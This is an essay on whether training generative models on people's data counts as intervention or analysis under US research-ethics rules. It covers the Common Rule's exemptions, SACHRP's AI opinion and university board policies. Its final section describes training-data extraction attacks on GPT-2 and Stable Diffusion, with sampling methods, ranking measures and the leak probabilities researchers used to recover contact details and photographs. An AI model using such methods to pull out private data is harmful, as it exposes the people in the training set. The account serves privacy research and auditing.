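# Is training a generative model on someone's data an intervention or a mere analysis?

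## How research rules separate intervening on people from analysing their data

Research ethics governs what investigators may do to people and with information about them. In the United States, as in most countries, a committee called an ethics board must approve much of this research before it starts. The need for review is easy to see when investigators give volunteers an untested drug. But much research only studies data that a hospital, school or website has already collected for its own purposes. This is called secondary research, and it usually gets lighter review, or none.

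Developers train a generative model by adjusting a program on many examples until it can produce new text, images or records like them. Training looks like secondary research because it uses stored data and can happen without the knowledge of the people the data came from. But unlike a table or a graph, the trained model may reproduce a patient's notes, imitate one writer's style, or produce messages that somebody then uses to sway the people whose posts it was trained on. This raises the questions of whether training such a model on someone's data is an intervention on that person or a mere analysis, and whether the answer should decide how much review the work gets.

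In the US, the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, known as the Common Rule, puts the distinction between intervening on people and analysing their data into definitions that ethics boards have to apply. It dates from 1991 and rests on the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Sixteen federal departments and agencies revised it heavily in January 2017, and the revised version has applied since January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

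### Two routes to being a human subject

The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the rule for health research and trains the people who apply it. Its *Lesson 2* teaches investigators to ask, in order, whether an activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. Research means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The questions about human subjects and exemption are harder to answer.

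*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the regulations of the Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things. The investigator may obtain information or biospecimens (such as blood or tissue) "through intervention or interaction with the individual", and then use, study or analyse them. Or the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" or identifiable biospecimens. We will call these the contact route and the data route.

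When research involves contact with people, "intervention" has a wider meaning than in a hospital. It covers physical procedures for gathering information or biospecimens, such as the regulation's example of drawing blood from a vein, and manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment for research purposes. OHRP gives the example of changing the background noise in a room to see how people's stress levels vary. "Interaction" is communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject, and an exchange of emails is enough.

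Under the rule, a procedure counts as an intervention only if it is performed "for research purposes". A nurse who takes blood to diagnose a patient has therefore not intervened, even if a researcher later asks the laboratory for the leftover blood. The patient may still become a human subject under the rule's provision on data, but only if the researcher can tell whose blood it is.

So analysis can be human subjects research too. An investigator who reads a thousand named medical charts has a thousand human subjects, even without meeting any of them. Classifying training as "only" analysis therefore does not take it outside the rule. Data work falls outside the rule, or needs little review, if nobody can readily identify the people or if an exemption applies.

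Private information includes what a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. It is identifiable when the investigator knows or can readily find out whose it is, or when the person's identity is associated with the information. Whether information is identifiable therefore depends on the investigator and the setting. The University of North Carolina's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule* gives the example of fingerprints, which are not identifiable to a researcher who has no access to the code linking them to names. A genome sequence without a name or address attached is not identifiable either, as the Congressional Research Service notes, even though little else is as specific to one person (or to identical twins).

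Research on de-identified data, meaning data stripped of names and other direct identifiers, therefore normally involves no human subjects. But under Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens*, if an investigator receives coded data and then unexpectedly learns who someone is, the project involves human subjects from then on and needs ethics board review unless an exemption applies.

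Two further details of the definition matter for generative models. Because it includes the verb "generates", an investigator who starts with information that identifies nobody can acquire a human subject by producing information that identifies somebody. The phrase "about whom" makes the subject the person the information concerns, who need not be the person who supplied it. When an investigator asks mothers only about their newborns, for example, OHRP counts only the newborns as subjects. By the same reasoning, a chart that mentions the patient's living sister and her depression contains information about two people.

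The agencies expected identification to get easier, so the revised rule obliges them to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and then at least every four years, and to list any techniques that turn unidentified material into identifiable information. They expected whole genome sequencing to be among the first techniques they would assess. But HHS said in its commentary on the revision that an investigator does not hold identifiable information merely by having data to which such a technique might apply. The information becomes identifiable only when the investigator applies the technique.

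### Exemption 4

If the data are identifiable, the people behind them are human subjects, but the work may still be exempt from most of the rule's requirements, including full ethics board review. The most important of the eight exemptions for stored data is the fourth, at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), which Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* reprints in full. It covers secondary research for which the rule requires no consent, provided the research meets at least one of four criteria.

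The public-data exemption covers identifiable private information that is publicly available. The agencies meant it to include archives in a public library, government records open on request, and commercial collections that anyone can consult by registering or paying a fee. They explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) that review by a board would not reduce the risk in such cases. Much of the text that developers gather from the web does not need this exemption, because a post that anyone can read is hardly private information.

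Under the no-identifiers part of the exemption, the investigator may look at identifiable records but must record the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, either directly or through a linking code. The investigator also must not contact or re-identify the subjects. UNC gives the example of a researcher who sees names in a clinical database but downloads the data without them. Before the revision, the exemption covered only data that existed when the study began. It now also covers records that a clinic will collect next year for its own purposes.

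The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the US law on the privacy of medical records. The HIPAA limb exempts research that involves "only information collection and analysis" of identifiable health information, provided that HIPAA already regulates the investigator's use of it. Under this limb, the investigator may keep the names. HIPAA already requires the patient to authorise the use, unless an ethics board or a privacy board waives the requirement, and the agencies thought a second layer of protection would be burdensome and confusing. Some commenters on the draft objected that HIPAA's privacy safeguards were never meant to replace ethical and scientific review.

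The government-data provision covers research by or on behalf of a federal agency, using information the government generated or collected for purposes other than research. The agency must keep the data in systems that comply with specified federal privacy statutes.

It would be wrong to conclude that the rule exempts analysis and reviews interventions. Some interventions are exempt as well. Exemption 3 covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults, such as having them play an online game or divide a small sum of money with someone else. These have to be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to leave any significant lasting mark. The adult must also agree beforehand, and if the study involves deception, the adult must have agreed to being misled. Exemption 4 has no counterpart to this. The people in the database need not agree to anything under the Common Rule, and usually they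 never learn of the study. Agreement thus separates the two kinds of exempt research more sharply than physical contact does. (Two other exemptions, for secondary research with "broad consent", do depend on people having agreed in advance to unspecified future studies, but investigators are free to use exemption 4 instead where it fits.)

An exemption also has to cover every part of people's involvement in the research. A project that analyses stored records and then offers the patients a new treatment by letter, to see how they respond, cannot qualify for exemption 4 just because the records analysis would.

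The agencies wrote these rules before generative models were widely used, and whether exemption 4 suits AI is now disputed. The Congressional Research Service lists this question among issues policymakers may want to consider, and WHO (2026) has called for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research.

### Two ideas of risk

The lighter treatment of stored data rests on a judgment about what can go wrong. In a drug trial, the procedure may injure someone. Secondary research involves no procedure, and the agencies described its risks as "largely informational, not physical". Informational risk is the risk of harm from what becomes known or inferred about a person, such as when an employer learns of a diagnosis or a family learns of a paternity test. In the Federal Register notice, the agencies called such harms potentially significant, but saw them as arising mainly from improper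 disclosure.

If the danger is disclosure, removing names and restricting access to the database deals with most of it, and an ethics board has little to add. This argument is sound as long as whatever leaves the database (a table, a regression coefficient, a published average) reveals little about any individual, but it weakens if the output can reveal individual records.

The rule's general measure of danger is "minimal risk", which a study meets when its expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more serious than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. HHS considered publishing a list of qualifying activities but left it out of the 2017 revision and kept the definition unchanged. The comparison works well for a blood sample but is much harder to apply to the chance that a stranger will recover a sentence from somebody's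 psychiatric notes, because no routine examination carries a comparable risk and people differ on what privacy they can ordinarily expect.

Exemption 4 also does not require an investigator who satisfies one of its four limbs to show that the risk is minimal. The minimal-risk standard applies when research on identifiable data does not qualify for an exemption and the investigator wants to proceed without asking each person for consent. A board may then waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. A board considering a waiver for a model trained on a hundred thousand named charts would have to judge how much the finished model might reveal about the patients.

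### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, usually because the agency funds it. Under HHS regulations, an institution must give the funding agency a written assurance that it will comply, and must certify that an ethics board has approved any non-exempt research before that research begins. Many universities and hospitals choose to apply the rule to all their research on people, whoever pays for it.

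A company that trains a model with its own money on data from its own users has usually made no such promise, so the rule does not cover it, however sensitive the data. Often the work also isn't "research" as the rule defines it, because the company aims to build a product it can sell, not to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The agencies proposed extending the rule to some clinical trials without federal funding but dropped the plan, saying that it needed further deliberation. That proposal would not have covered training models on stored data. Other laws may still apply, including state privacy statutes and the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules for studies of medical products. But if a hospital with a federal grant and a technology firm without one run the same training code on similar records, only the hospital has to ask whether its patients are human subjects.

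The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, counts research on identifiable human data as research involving human participants. It calls for free and informed consent to the collection, storage and foreseeable secondary use of identifiable or re-identifiable data. Where consent is impossible or impracticable, it allows secondary research on stored data only after a research ethics committee has approved the work.

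The word "re-identifiable" in the Declaration of Helsinki covers data that a US investigator could treat as involving no human subjects. A companion text, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei*, also covers uses of health databases outside research, including commercial ones, except for treating the individual patient. Under its current version, the use of data from people who can consent must be voluntary, though doctors and lawyers debated what should count as valid consent, and what might replace it, at the association's *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026). Neither declaration binds a company the way a statute would. US agencies removed a reference to Helsinki from the Common Rule in 2017, reasoning that the association could change the text without them.

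### What training does with one record

Classifying training as intervention or analysis requires knowing what happens to a record during training. A generative model contains a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine what it produces. They start at more or less arbitrary values. During training, the computer repeatedly takes a record, calculates the probability the model currently gives to the record's contents, and changes the parameters slightly to raise that probability. For text, the model usually gives a probability to each word or fragment based on the words before it.

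Write θ for the parameters and x for the record. The loss ℓ(θ; x) measures how badly the model predicts x, and it is large when the model gives the actual contents a low probability. One step of training is then

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; x)

The gradient, ∇ℓ(θ; x), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise with a small increase in that parameter. Subtracting the gradient moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on this record. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps the step short. Developers usually average the gradients of a batch of records before each step, and many use refinements of the formula, but a record acts on the model in essentially this way.

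Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and only gives the probability p that the word "penicillin" comes next in a chart after "allergic to", with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5. The model is then trained on a chart in which the next word is "penicillin". The loss is −ln p, and its gradient is p − 1 = −0.5. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, θ moves from 0 to 0.05, and the probability rises slightly, to about 0.512. Training on this chart a hundred times, and on no others, would raise the probability to about 0.90. In ordinary training, thousands of other charts also change θ, some with "latex" or "peanuts" in that place, so the model retains mostly the pattern that the charts have in common.

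Deleting the chart now leaves the parameter at 0.05. The list of parameters has no row for the patient, so there is nothing obvious to erase. The developer also cannot just reverse the step that the chart caused, because the computer calculated every later step from parameter values the chart had already changed. The dependable way to get the model that would have existed without this patient is to train again without the chart.

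Training a generative model differs from older kinds of analysis in how much of the data the result can hold. A regression with twenty coefficients is too small to store anyone's chart, whereas a model with billions of parameters can sometimes retain particular examples closely enough to repeat them. Researchers have measured this phenomenon, called memorization, by getting trained models to output their training data. Persistence alone does not set training apart, since a published table also outlives the charts behind it. The formula does not either, since statisticians also use it to fit ordinary regressions that predict which patients will return to hospital, and nobody calls that an intervention on the patients.

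### One patient, three uses

Suppose a US hospital has federal funding for a study of diabetes. An investigator takes a blood sample from a living patient for the study. A colleague opens the patient's chart and counts the patient among diabetics over sixty. A third member of the team adds the chart, with thousands of others, to the training data of a model that generates likely future medical histories.

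| Act | Route to being a human subject | Likely treatment under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing blood for the study | Contact: a physical procedure to gather a biospecimen | Ethics board review, possibly by a faster procedure if the risk is minimal; consent unless the board waives it |
| Counting the chart in a table | Data, if the chart is identifiable to the investigator | Exempt if the investigator records no identifiers, or if HIPAA regulates the use; outside the rule if the chart arrives de-identified |
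| Training the generative model on the chart | Data, on the same condition | On an ordinary reading, the same as for the table |

Training a generative model on a patient's chart falls under analysis because nothing in the definition of intervention fits it. The research team performs no procedure on the patient and does not manipulate the patient or the patient's surroundings. There is also no interaction, because the team does not communicate with the patient. The team does "use" the chart, and if HIPAA governs the hospital's records, the HIPAA limb of the exemption seems to apply directly, provided that training counts as "information collection and analysis". The regulation does not define analysis, but fitting a regression surely qualifies, so it is hard to see what in the text would justify a board in refusing the exemption for training.

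The no-identifiers limb is harder to apply because it depends on how the investigator records the information. This is easy to check for the table, where the record is a number on a page. For the model, one would have to decide whether adjusting parameters amounts to recording the chart and, if so, whether anyone could readily ascertain the patient's identity from the result. The drafters were writing about notes and data files, and their text does not cover a list of numbers that a reader cannot interpret but that may yield a passage of the chart when given the right prompt.

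The two uses of the chart can also differ later. The count will never become information about this patient, but a team member might prompt the finished model and get back a paragraph with the patient's name and diagnosis. The investigator would then arguably have "generated" identifiable private information, which would reopen the data route even if the hospital had supplied charts it believed to be de-identified. HHS's position on identifying techniques suggests by analogy that merely possessing a model with this capacity does not count as generating such information. The analogy is inexact, because the department was discussing biospecimens and data sets and had genome sequencing chiefly in mind. If it holds, the training run stays exempt or unregulated, while the risk depends on what somebody does with the model afterwards. That person may be outside the team, and the promise not to re-identify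 subjects binds only the investigator who made it.

Nothing so far has changed the patient's life. If the investigators then run a trial in which the model's forecasts help decide which drug the patient gets, they are manipulating the patient's treatment for research purposes. That is an intervention on any reading of the rule and needs its own review, whatever the team concluded about the training.

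## The debate over exempting AI training from ethics review

On an ordinary reading of the Common Rule, a hospital that trains a generative model on its patients' charts needs no full ethics review. In October 2022 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a group of expert volunteers that had advised HHS since 2003, largely accepted that reading but argued that it protects people too little. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) answers ten questions, including when the people in a training set are human subjects and when the work is exempt. The answers are not binding, and they were published six weeks before ChatGPT was released. The committee was thinking more about photographs of faces and diagnostic tools than about models that generate text.

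### Compliant but not protective

People who train AI usually reuse data, such as medical records or social media posts, that someone else collected for another purpose. The collection was therefore not research, and SACHRP thought the reuse mostly fits exemption 4, either because the data is public or because it has no identifiers. The committee saw little "wiggle room" in the text and did not accuse ethics boards of misreading it. It objected that the drafters had weighed new knowledge against people's control over their data before large-scale AI was common. It said AI researchers were now "taking advantage of research exemptions that were not developed for this purpose", and it called much of their work "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective".

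The committee worried that people might not have written public posts had they known how the posts would later be used. Patients have even less choice, because they have to hand over information to get care. Removing names protects people less than it used to, since researchers can combine data sets to identify them. The committee knew of techniques that make anonymity more robust, but they are complex and often make the data less useful. It expected few researchers to adopt them unless regulators required it.

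Some people argue that collecting data only to train or test an algorithm is not research, because it does not aim at generalizable knowledge. SACHRP accepted this argument only for an algorithm that nobody will apply beyond the original data set. It compared a tool meant for a wider community, or for data not yet collected, to a diagnostic test, which makers develop on a sample of people and doctors then use on others. It concluded that such a tool should get "the same degree of regulatory oversight" as an in vitro diagnostic device, a test run on samples such as blood.

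Taken literally, that conclusion goes much further than the rest of the opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research* (Pratt, 2025), a set of training slides from the ethics board office at the University of California San Diego, points out that the Food and Drug Administration's rules have no exempt categories like those in the Common Rule. Those rules also count people as subjects even if an investigator uses an experimental device only on their specimens. If AI tools got the same treatment, ethics boards would have to review much of the work that SACHRP had just placed under exemption 4. The committee did not explain how to reconcile the two positions. It may have meant only that building such a tool is research. Even then, a developer could no longer avoid the rule by calling the model a product.

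### Information "about" a person

The Common Rule protects the individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. SACHRP asked whether photographs that a researcher scrapes from websites to characterise human faces in general are about the people in them, if the researcher has no interest in any one of them. If they are not, hardly any training data would involve a human subject, because developers seldom want to learn about a particular contributor.

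The committee observed that one could say the same of laboratory values researchers collect to establish a blood test's normal range. It declined to make "about whom" a separate criterion because it believed that the drafters had not intended one and that deciding the point each time would unnecessarily complicate exemption decisions.

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) note in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that research need not be about the individual. A study of how a treatment affects blood pressure is meant to produce knowledge about a population, but each reading is still information about one patient. By the same logic, a photograph of a face is information about the person in it, whatever the researcher hopes to learn from a million such photographs.

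This doesn't settle the matter for everything people write. Kaushik and colleagues were concerned with crowdworkers, whom researchers pay online for small tasks such as labelling text. When a worker marks the parts of speech in a sentence, the labels come from the worker but describe the sentence. Kaushik and colleagues regard such workers as extra members of the research team. Researchers sometimes do the same labelling themselves, and nobody considers them their own research subjects. But workers become subjects when the team studies their behaviour, as in an experiment that paid some workers an extra 15 cents for every question that fooled a model.

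A crowdworker who deals directly with researchers may thus not count as a human subject, while a patient who never hears of a study can. Ethics boards disagree about crowdworkers. Whittier College's policy tends to exclude interviews about things or products, whereas Loyola University's counts people as subjects if researchers interact with them and publish the data. Researchers rarely raise the question. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at the main language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, 14 mentioned ethics board review or an exemption.

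Whether information is about someone can also change after researchers collect it. Kaushik and colleagues describe a team that took published data sets, in which crowdworkers appeared only under anonymous codes, and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. The same texts then served as information about the workers who wrote them. Something similar can happen with a generative model, because its developer does not fix in advance what people will use it for. A forum post about baking helps a model write about bread, and somebody may later use the same model to imitate the person who wrote the post. If SACHRP had made "about whom" a test, boards would have applied it at the time of training and missed the later use.

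### Virtual subjects

SACHRP instead considered AI new because it lets researchers use or generate identifiable private information without intervention or interaction. Researchers have long used stored information without contacting anyone, so the new part is generating it. To learn something a person had told nobody, an investigator usually had to question or examine them, which made them a human subject. A model can infer undisclosed facts from patterns in the data without that contact. The person then counts as a subject only if the investigator can readily identify them.

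SACHRP feared that researchers could create "virtual subjects" in this way and study them without following the regulations. Suppose a team trains a model on de-identified medical and shopping records, and the model reconstructs one woman's pregnancies, drinking and psychiatric treatment without giving her name. The team could study her for years without asking an ethics board. The committee asked whether this differs meaningfully from research on identifiable data, and whether people would consider it a violation of their privacy. It urged the health secretary to consider whether identifiability is still a useful limit on federal protection.

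The committee raised these as questions and offered no evidence of how the public would answer them. Its worry is well founded when the reconstruction closely matches one real person, because an acquaintance who knows a few of the facts could recognise her. The worry is much weaker when the model blends thousands of patients into a typical one, which exposes nobody. Identifiability is therefore still worth checking, but the check has to cover the model's output as well as its training data. This matters in practice because some institutions have waived ethics review for studies that use synthetic patients.

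### Promises that bind only the investigator

The no-identifiers provision of exemption 4 relies on the investigator's promises not to contact or re-identify the subjects. This works for a spreadsheet on a hospital's own computers, because most of the people who could misuse it made those promises.

Suppose a team trains a model on discharge letters, meets every condition of the exemption and puts the model online. A journalist asks it about a rare disease in a small town, and the answer identifies a patient. The journalist promised nothing and is not doing research, so nobody has broken the rule. A marketing firm then uses the model to draft and send letters to people with the same disease, but the investigators themselves have not contacted any patients. If a researcher at another university prompts the model and obtains the patient's name, the patient arguably becomes a human subject in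 a study at a university they have no connection to.

The original exemption stands in all of these cases because it depended on the investigators' own conduct. For public data and HIPAA-regulated data, the exemption does not even require investigators to promise not to contact or re-identify people.

Kaushik and colleagues found a similar gap in crowdwork. One team can collect data from workers and release it in anonymous form without analysing the workers themselves, and a second team can then analyse it. Both teams might avoid ethics review, though a single team doing both would need it. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the list of things an investigator may do with information obtained through contact, so that the first team would need approval. Their amendment would not cover a model trained on stored records, because its developers contacted nobody. But a similar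 rule could exempt training a model for use inside the hospital and require a board to review its release. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest that boards assess a whole portfolio of related studies at once, which is harder for a general-purpose model because its developers cannot list its future uses.

### The earlier argument over big data

In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) identified the common source of these gaps while the agencies were still revising the Common Rule. They argued that the rule assumes the risk to people depends on what kind of data an investigator obtains and how, not on what the investigator does with it afterwards. Zimmer (2015), in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, had also found gaps in how researchers and boards thought about privacy, consent and harm.

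Metcalf and Crawford cited New York City's release of records of 173 million taxi rides, with the drivers' medallion numbers scrambled. Others soon unscrambled the numbers and could work out a driver's annual income. One analyst combined the records with other public information to predict the home addresses of people who frequented strip clubs. Another guessed which drivers were devout Muslims from whether they stopped at prayer times. A researcher could have done all this with data that were already public, without contacting anyone.

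Their other main example was an actual intervention, in which Facebook altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. Facebook shared the results with Jeff Hancock, a social scientist then at Cornell University, who co-wrote the 2014 paper. According to the journal's editor, Cornell's ethics board approved Hancock's part because the data already existed when he joined. Facebook, as a private company, did not need a board's approval. Because the company ran the experiment and the academic analysed the results, no ethics board had to review the manipulation itself.

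Metcalf and Crawford also asked whether predictions might themselves be interventions, and left the question open. It applies directly to generative models, which produce text by predicting the next word. But a prediction that nobody acts on doesn't change the person's life. Metcalf and Crawford mention a Brazilian study that linked bank data to Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit clustered together socially. The researchers suggested that lenders could judge applicants by their connections. A bank that did so would change what happened to applicants, which the study alone would not do. The question is therefore a reason to examine how people use predictions, but not to treat every prediction as an intervention.

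### The case for exemption

In 2015, HHS proposed removing more low-risk research from the rule entirely, arguing that the protections were "an unnecessary use of time and resources" for such studies, while the benefits of the research could be substantial. Researchers still complain about the burden. A 2025 National Academies report proposed 53 ways to lighten research regulation, some of them for research on people, according to *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

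Review can also lead to deaths by slowing or stopping useful work. Although Metcalf and Crawford wanted more oversight of data science, they cite a simple checklist for inserting catheters in intensive care that saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. The research team faced penalties for not getting consent from every patient and practitioner. They also discuss the legal scholar Michelle Meyer's "A/B illusion", the habit of scrutinising a change being tested while ignoring the untested practice it might replace. For example, a hospital may face more questions for training a model to test whether it predicts sepsis than for continuing to use a bad scoring chart.

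Defenders can also point out that in 2004 SACHRP argued for lighter rules on research with existing records, saying there had been "few, if any, reported abuses" under the Common Rule's older standard for identifiable information. And asking everyone in a large training set for consent is usually impracticable.

SACHRP's 2022 opinion also supports exemption, though the committee did not present it that way. The committee expected most AI research that required review to count as minimal risk, go through a faster procedure and receive a waiver of consent. It also expected most boards to think themselves barred from weighing the long-range effects of applying the results. Yet it believed that the most important harms of AI fall on groups, through profiling or entrenched bias. It cited genomic research at Arizona State University with samples from the Havasupai Tribe, which had raised concerns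 for the tribe as a group. A board may count benefits to society in a study's favour but, on this reading, may not count such group harms against it. Abolishing the exemption without changing what boards may consider would therefore produce more paperwork and little extra protection.

The other defences are weaker for generative models. The agencies judged the risk to be low when the usual output was a table or an average. Past reports of abuse are also a poor guide, because patients whose letters turn up in a stranger's chat session will probably never find out. The difficulty of getting consent justifies waiving consent but not all review, since a board can ask whether a team has tested its model for leaks and who will have access to it without contacting patients.

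### How two university boards class training

In 2025, two American universities gave opposite answers on whether training with de-identified data needs to go before an ethics board. Pratt's January slides for UC San Diego apply the usual reading of the federal definitions. The University of Washington issued its own guidance for medical research in August.

| Work | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
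| Training an algorithm to detect bias on de-identified data (Pratt) | Not human subjects research | No contact and no identifiable private information |
| Using AI to look for trends in learning styles in student records (Pratt) | Exemption 4 | Identifiable records, no contact |
| Interviewing adults to train an AI to speak like a human (Pratt) | Exempt, as interview research | Contact |
| Collecting oral histories to train an AI in storytelling (Pratt) | Expedited review | Contact |
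| Some early AI development on de-identified medical data (University of Washington) | Board review, usually expedited | Possible re-identification |

The San Diego examples are classified by how the data reached the researchers, not by what the finished model might reveal. People who tell their life stories for an AI project know about it and have a reviewer, while people whose records arrive without names don't know about the project and have no reviewer. Pratt listed data sharing that was exempt or involved no human subjects among the AI work the office was seeing.

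The University of Washington, citing the risk of re-identification, changed its interpretation of "human subject" so that some AI research on de-identified data now needs review. The guidance applies when investigators in its School of Medicine lead studies that enrol the university's patients or use its medical data. The university's review board assesses development one stage at a time, from discovery through translation to deployment, and researchers must apply again or amend the study before each new stage. Among other things, the board considers whether a system might retain or disclose information beyond its intended scope.

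Washington did not have to call training an intervention to do this. Researchers who only reuse data can still file a shorter form called "No Contact" and may qualify for a waiver of consent. If they need consent, the consent form should explain the limits on removing a person's data from the model after that person withdraws. The stages, however, depend on whether the system can affect anyone's care, so putting a discovery-stage model online would not by itself move it up a stage, even though many more people could then query it.

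### What federal regulators have done since

HHS has not adopted SACHRP's recommendations on AI, and it ended the committee on March 31, 2025. Bourque and Hesse, two health lawyers at Holland & Knight, called ending the committee a "remarkable" development in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (2025) and listed the AI opinion among its recent work.

The agencies also appear to have missed the revised rule's deadlines for re-examining what counts as identifiable. Even counting from January 2019, when compliance began, the first review was due by January 2020 and the second by January 2024. SACHRP described the re-examination as overdue in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 overview mentions the duty but no completed review, and there is no sign that the agencies have published one. The rule, as reprinted in the University of Louisiana Monroe's *45 CFR 46 Subpart A*, allows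 them to change the interpretation of "identifiable" through guidance, without a new regulation.

HHS is now planning changes in the other direction. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering revising the Common Rule to reduce the burden on investigators and boards, partly by "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities". In *The Trump Administration Plans to Relax Oversight of Research on Humans*, written in Hebrew and published in October 2026, the Israeli science journalist Avi Blizovsky reports that HHS acknowledges some studies would get less oversight and institutions might apply the changes differently. HHS had not yet published the wording of the new exemptions, so it was unclear whether they would cover training a model on patients' records.

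## Recovering people's words and pictures from trained models

The agencies that exempted secondary research assumed that its results would reveal little about any one person. Since 2020, researchers have tested that assumption on generative models by trying to extract their training data. They have recovered private individuals' contact details, photographs of named people and nearly all of a 304-page novel, but they could not recover most of the training data.

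### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a specific piece of training data when its parameters hold that piece in some form. Extraction happens when somebody uses the model and it outputs that piece, verbatim or nearly so. Cooper explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that a model must have memorized a text before anyone can extract it. However, some memorized text may never come out. Researchers usually infer memorization from extraction because nobody can read a text directly from a model's parameters.

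That inference works only if the definition of extraction excludes trivial cases. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) called a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely output. Read literally, this covers every string, because many models will repeat a sentence on request. The researchers avoided the problem by using only short prompts. They also considered how many training documents contained the string, because a phone number from a single page may identify its owner, while a software licence that appears on thousands of web pages reveals nothing about anyone.

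Most researchers now test for extraction with a passage of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) from the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens and let it continue, taking the most likely token each time. Extraction succeeds only if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas a model could produce a short stock phrase like "please do not hesitate to contact me" without having memorized anyone's letter.

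### How likely a passage is to come back

The standard test gives a yes or a no. But many systems choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time, and a passage that fails the test may still turn up occasionally. The probabilistic version of the test measures how often. The model gives a probability to each of the 50 missing tokens, based on all the text before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance q that one sample reproduces the passage:

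q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product is tiny unless the model gives every token a probability close to 100%. If each token has a probability of 50%, q is about one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token, it is about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if q is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check this threshold, they measured q for books published after the models' training ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage had a q as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

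One sample fails to reproduce the passage with probability 1 − q. If the samples are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though a hundred samples contain one copy on average. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the formula in reverse, to find how many attempts give a chosen chance of success. At q = 0.01, 69 attempts give slightly better than even odds and 459 give 99%.

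Whether a leak counts as rare therefore depends on how much people use the model. A passage with q = 0.001 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts but is almost certain to appear in 10,000. A popular system could reach 10,000 attempts without anyone attacking it, but only if users happen to type the right opening. The developer can find the risk by running the model once over the passage, which gives the 50 probabilities directly.

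### Early extraction experiments

Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. They generated 600,000 samples, using three ways of starting the text, and ranked them by six measures meant to flag memorized text. One measure picked out text to which GPT-2 assigned high probability but that an ordinary compression program could not shorten much. They then chose 1,800 candidates, searched for them online and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorized.

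Most of the 604 were news, log files, licences and similar material. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers got this person's permission to use the example. Another gave the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

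All of this came from public web pages, so it would probably not have counted as private information under the Common Rule. But the person with the fax number had published it as a contact for a software project, not for strangers to extract from a language model. GPT-2 also reproduced some text that had since disappeared from its source pages. Memorization can harm people even when the output is false, because the model sometimes joined unrelated memorized fragments. One output described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named as the killer someone who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016.

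For pictures, an exact match is too strict a test, since two images can look identical and still differ in many pixels. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) instead counted an image as extracted if its average pixel difference from a training image fell below a set threshold. They studied Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They took the captions of the 350,000 images most often repeated in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they suspected memorization and compared those pictures with the original.

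This yielded 94 training images by the strict measure, and 109 when the researchers also counted matches they judged by eye. The images included company logos and photographs of people, such as a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz that the model reproduced from her name alone. Even among the most repeated images, the researchers recovered only about one in 3,000. In a separate experiment, they trained 16 models on a standard collection of small pictures and recovered 1,280 of the pictures.

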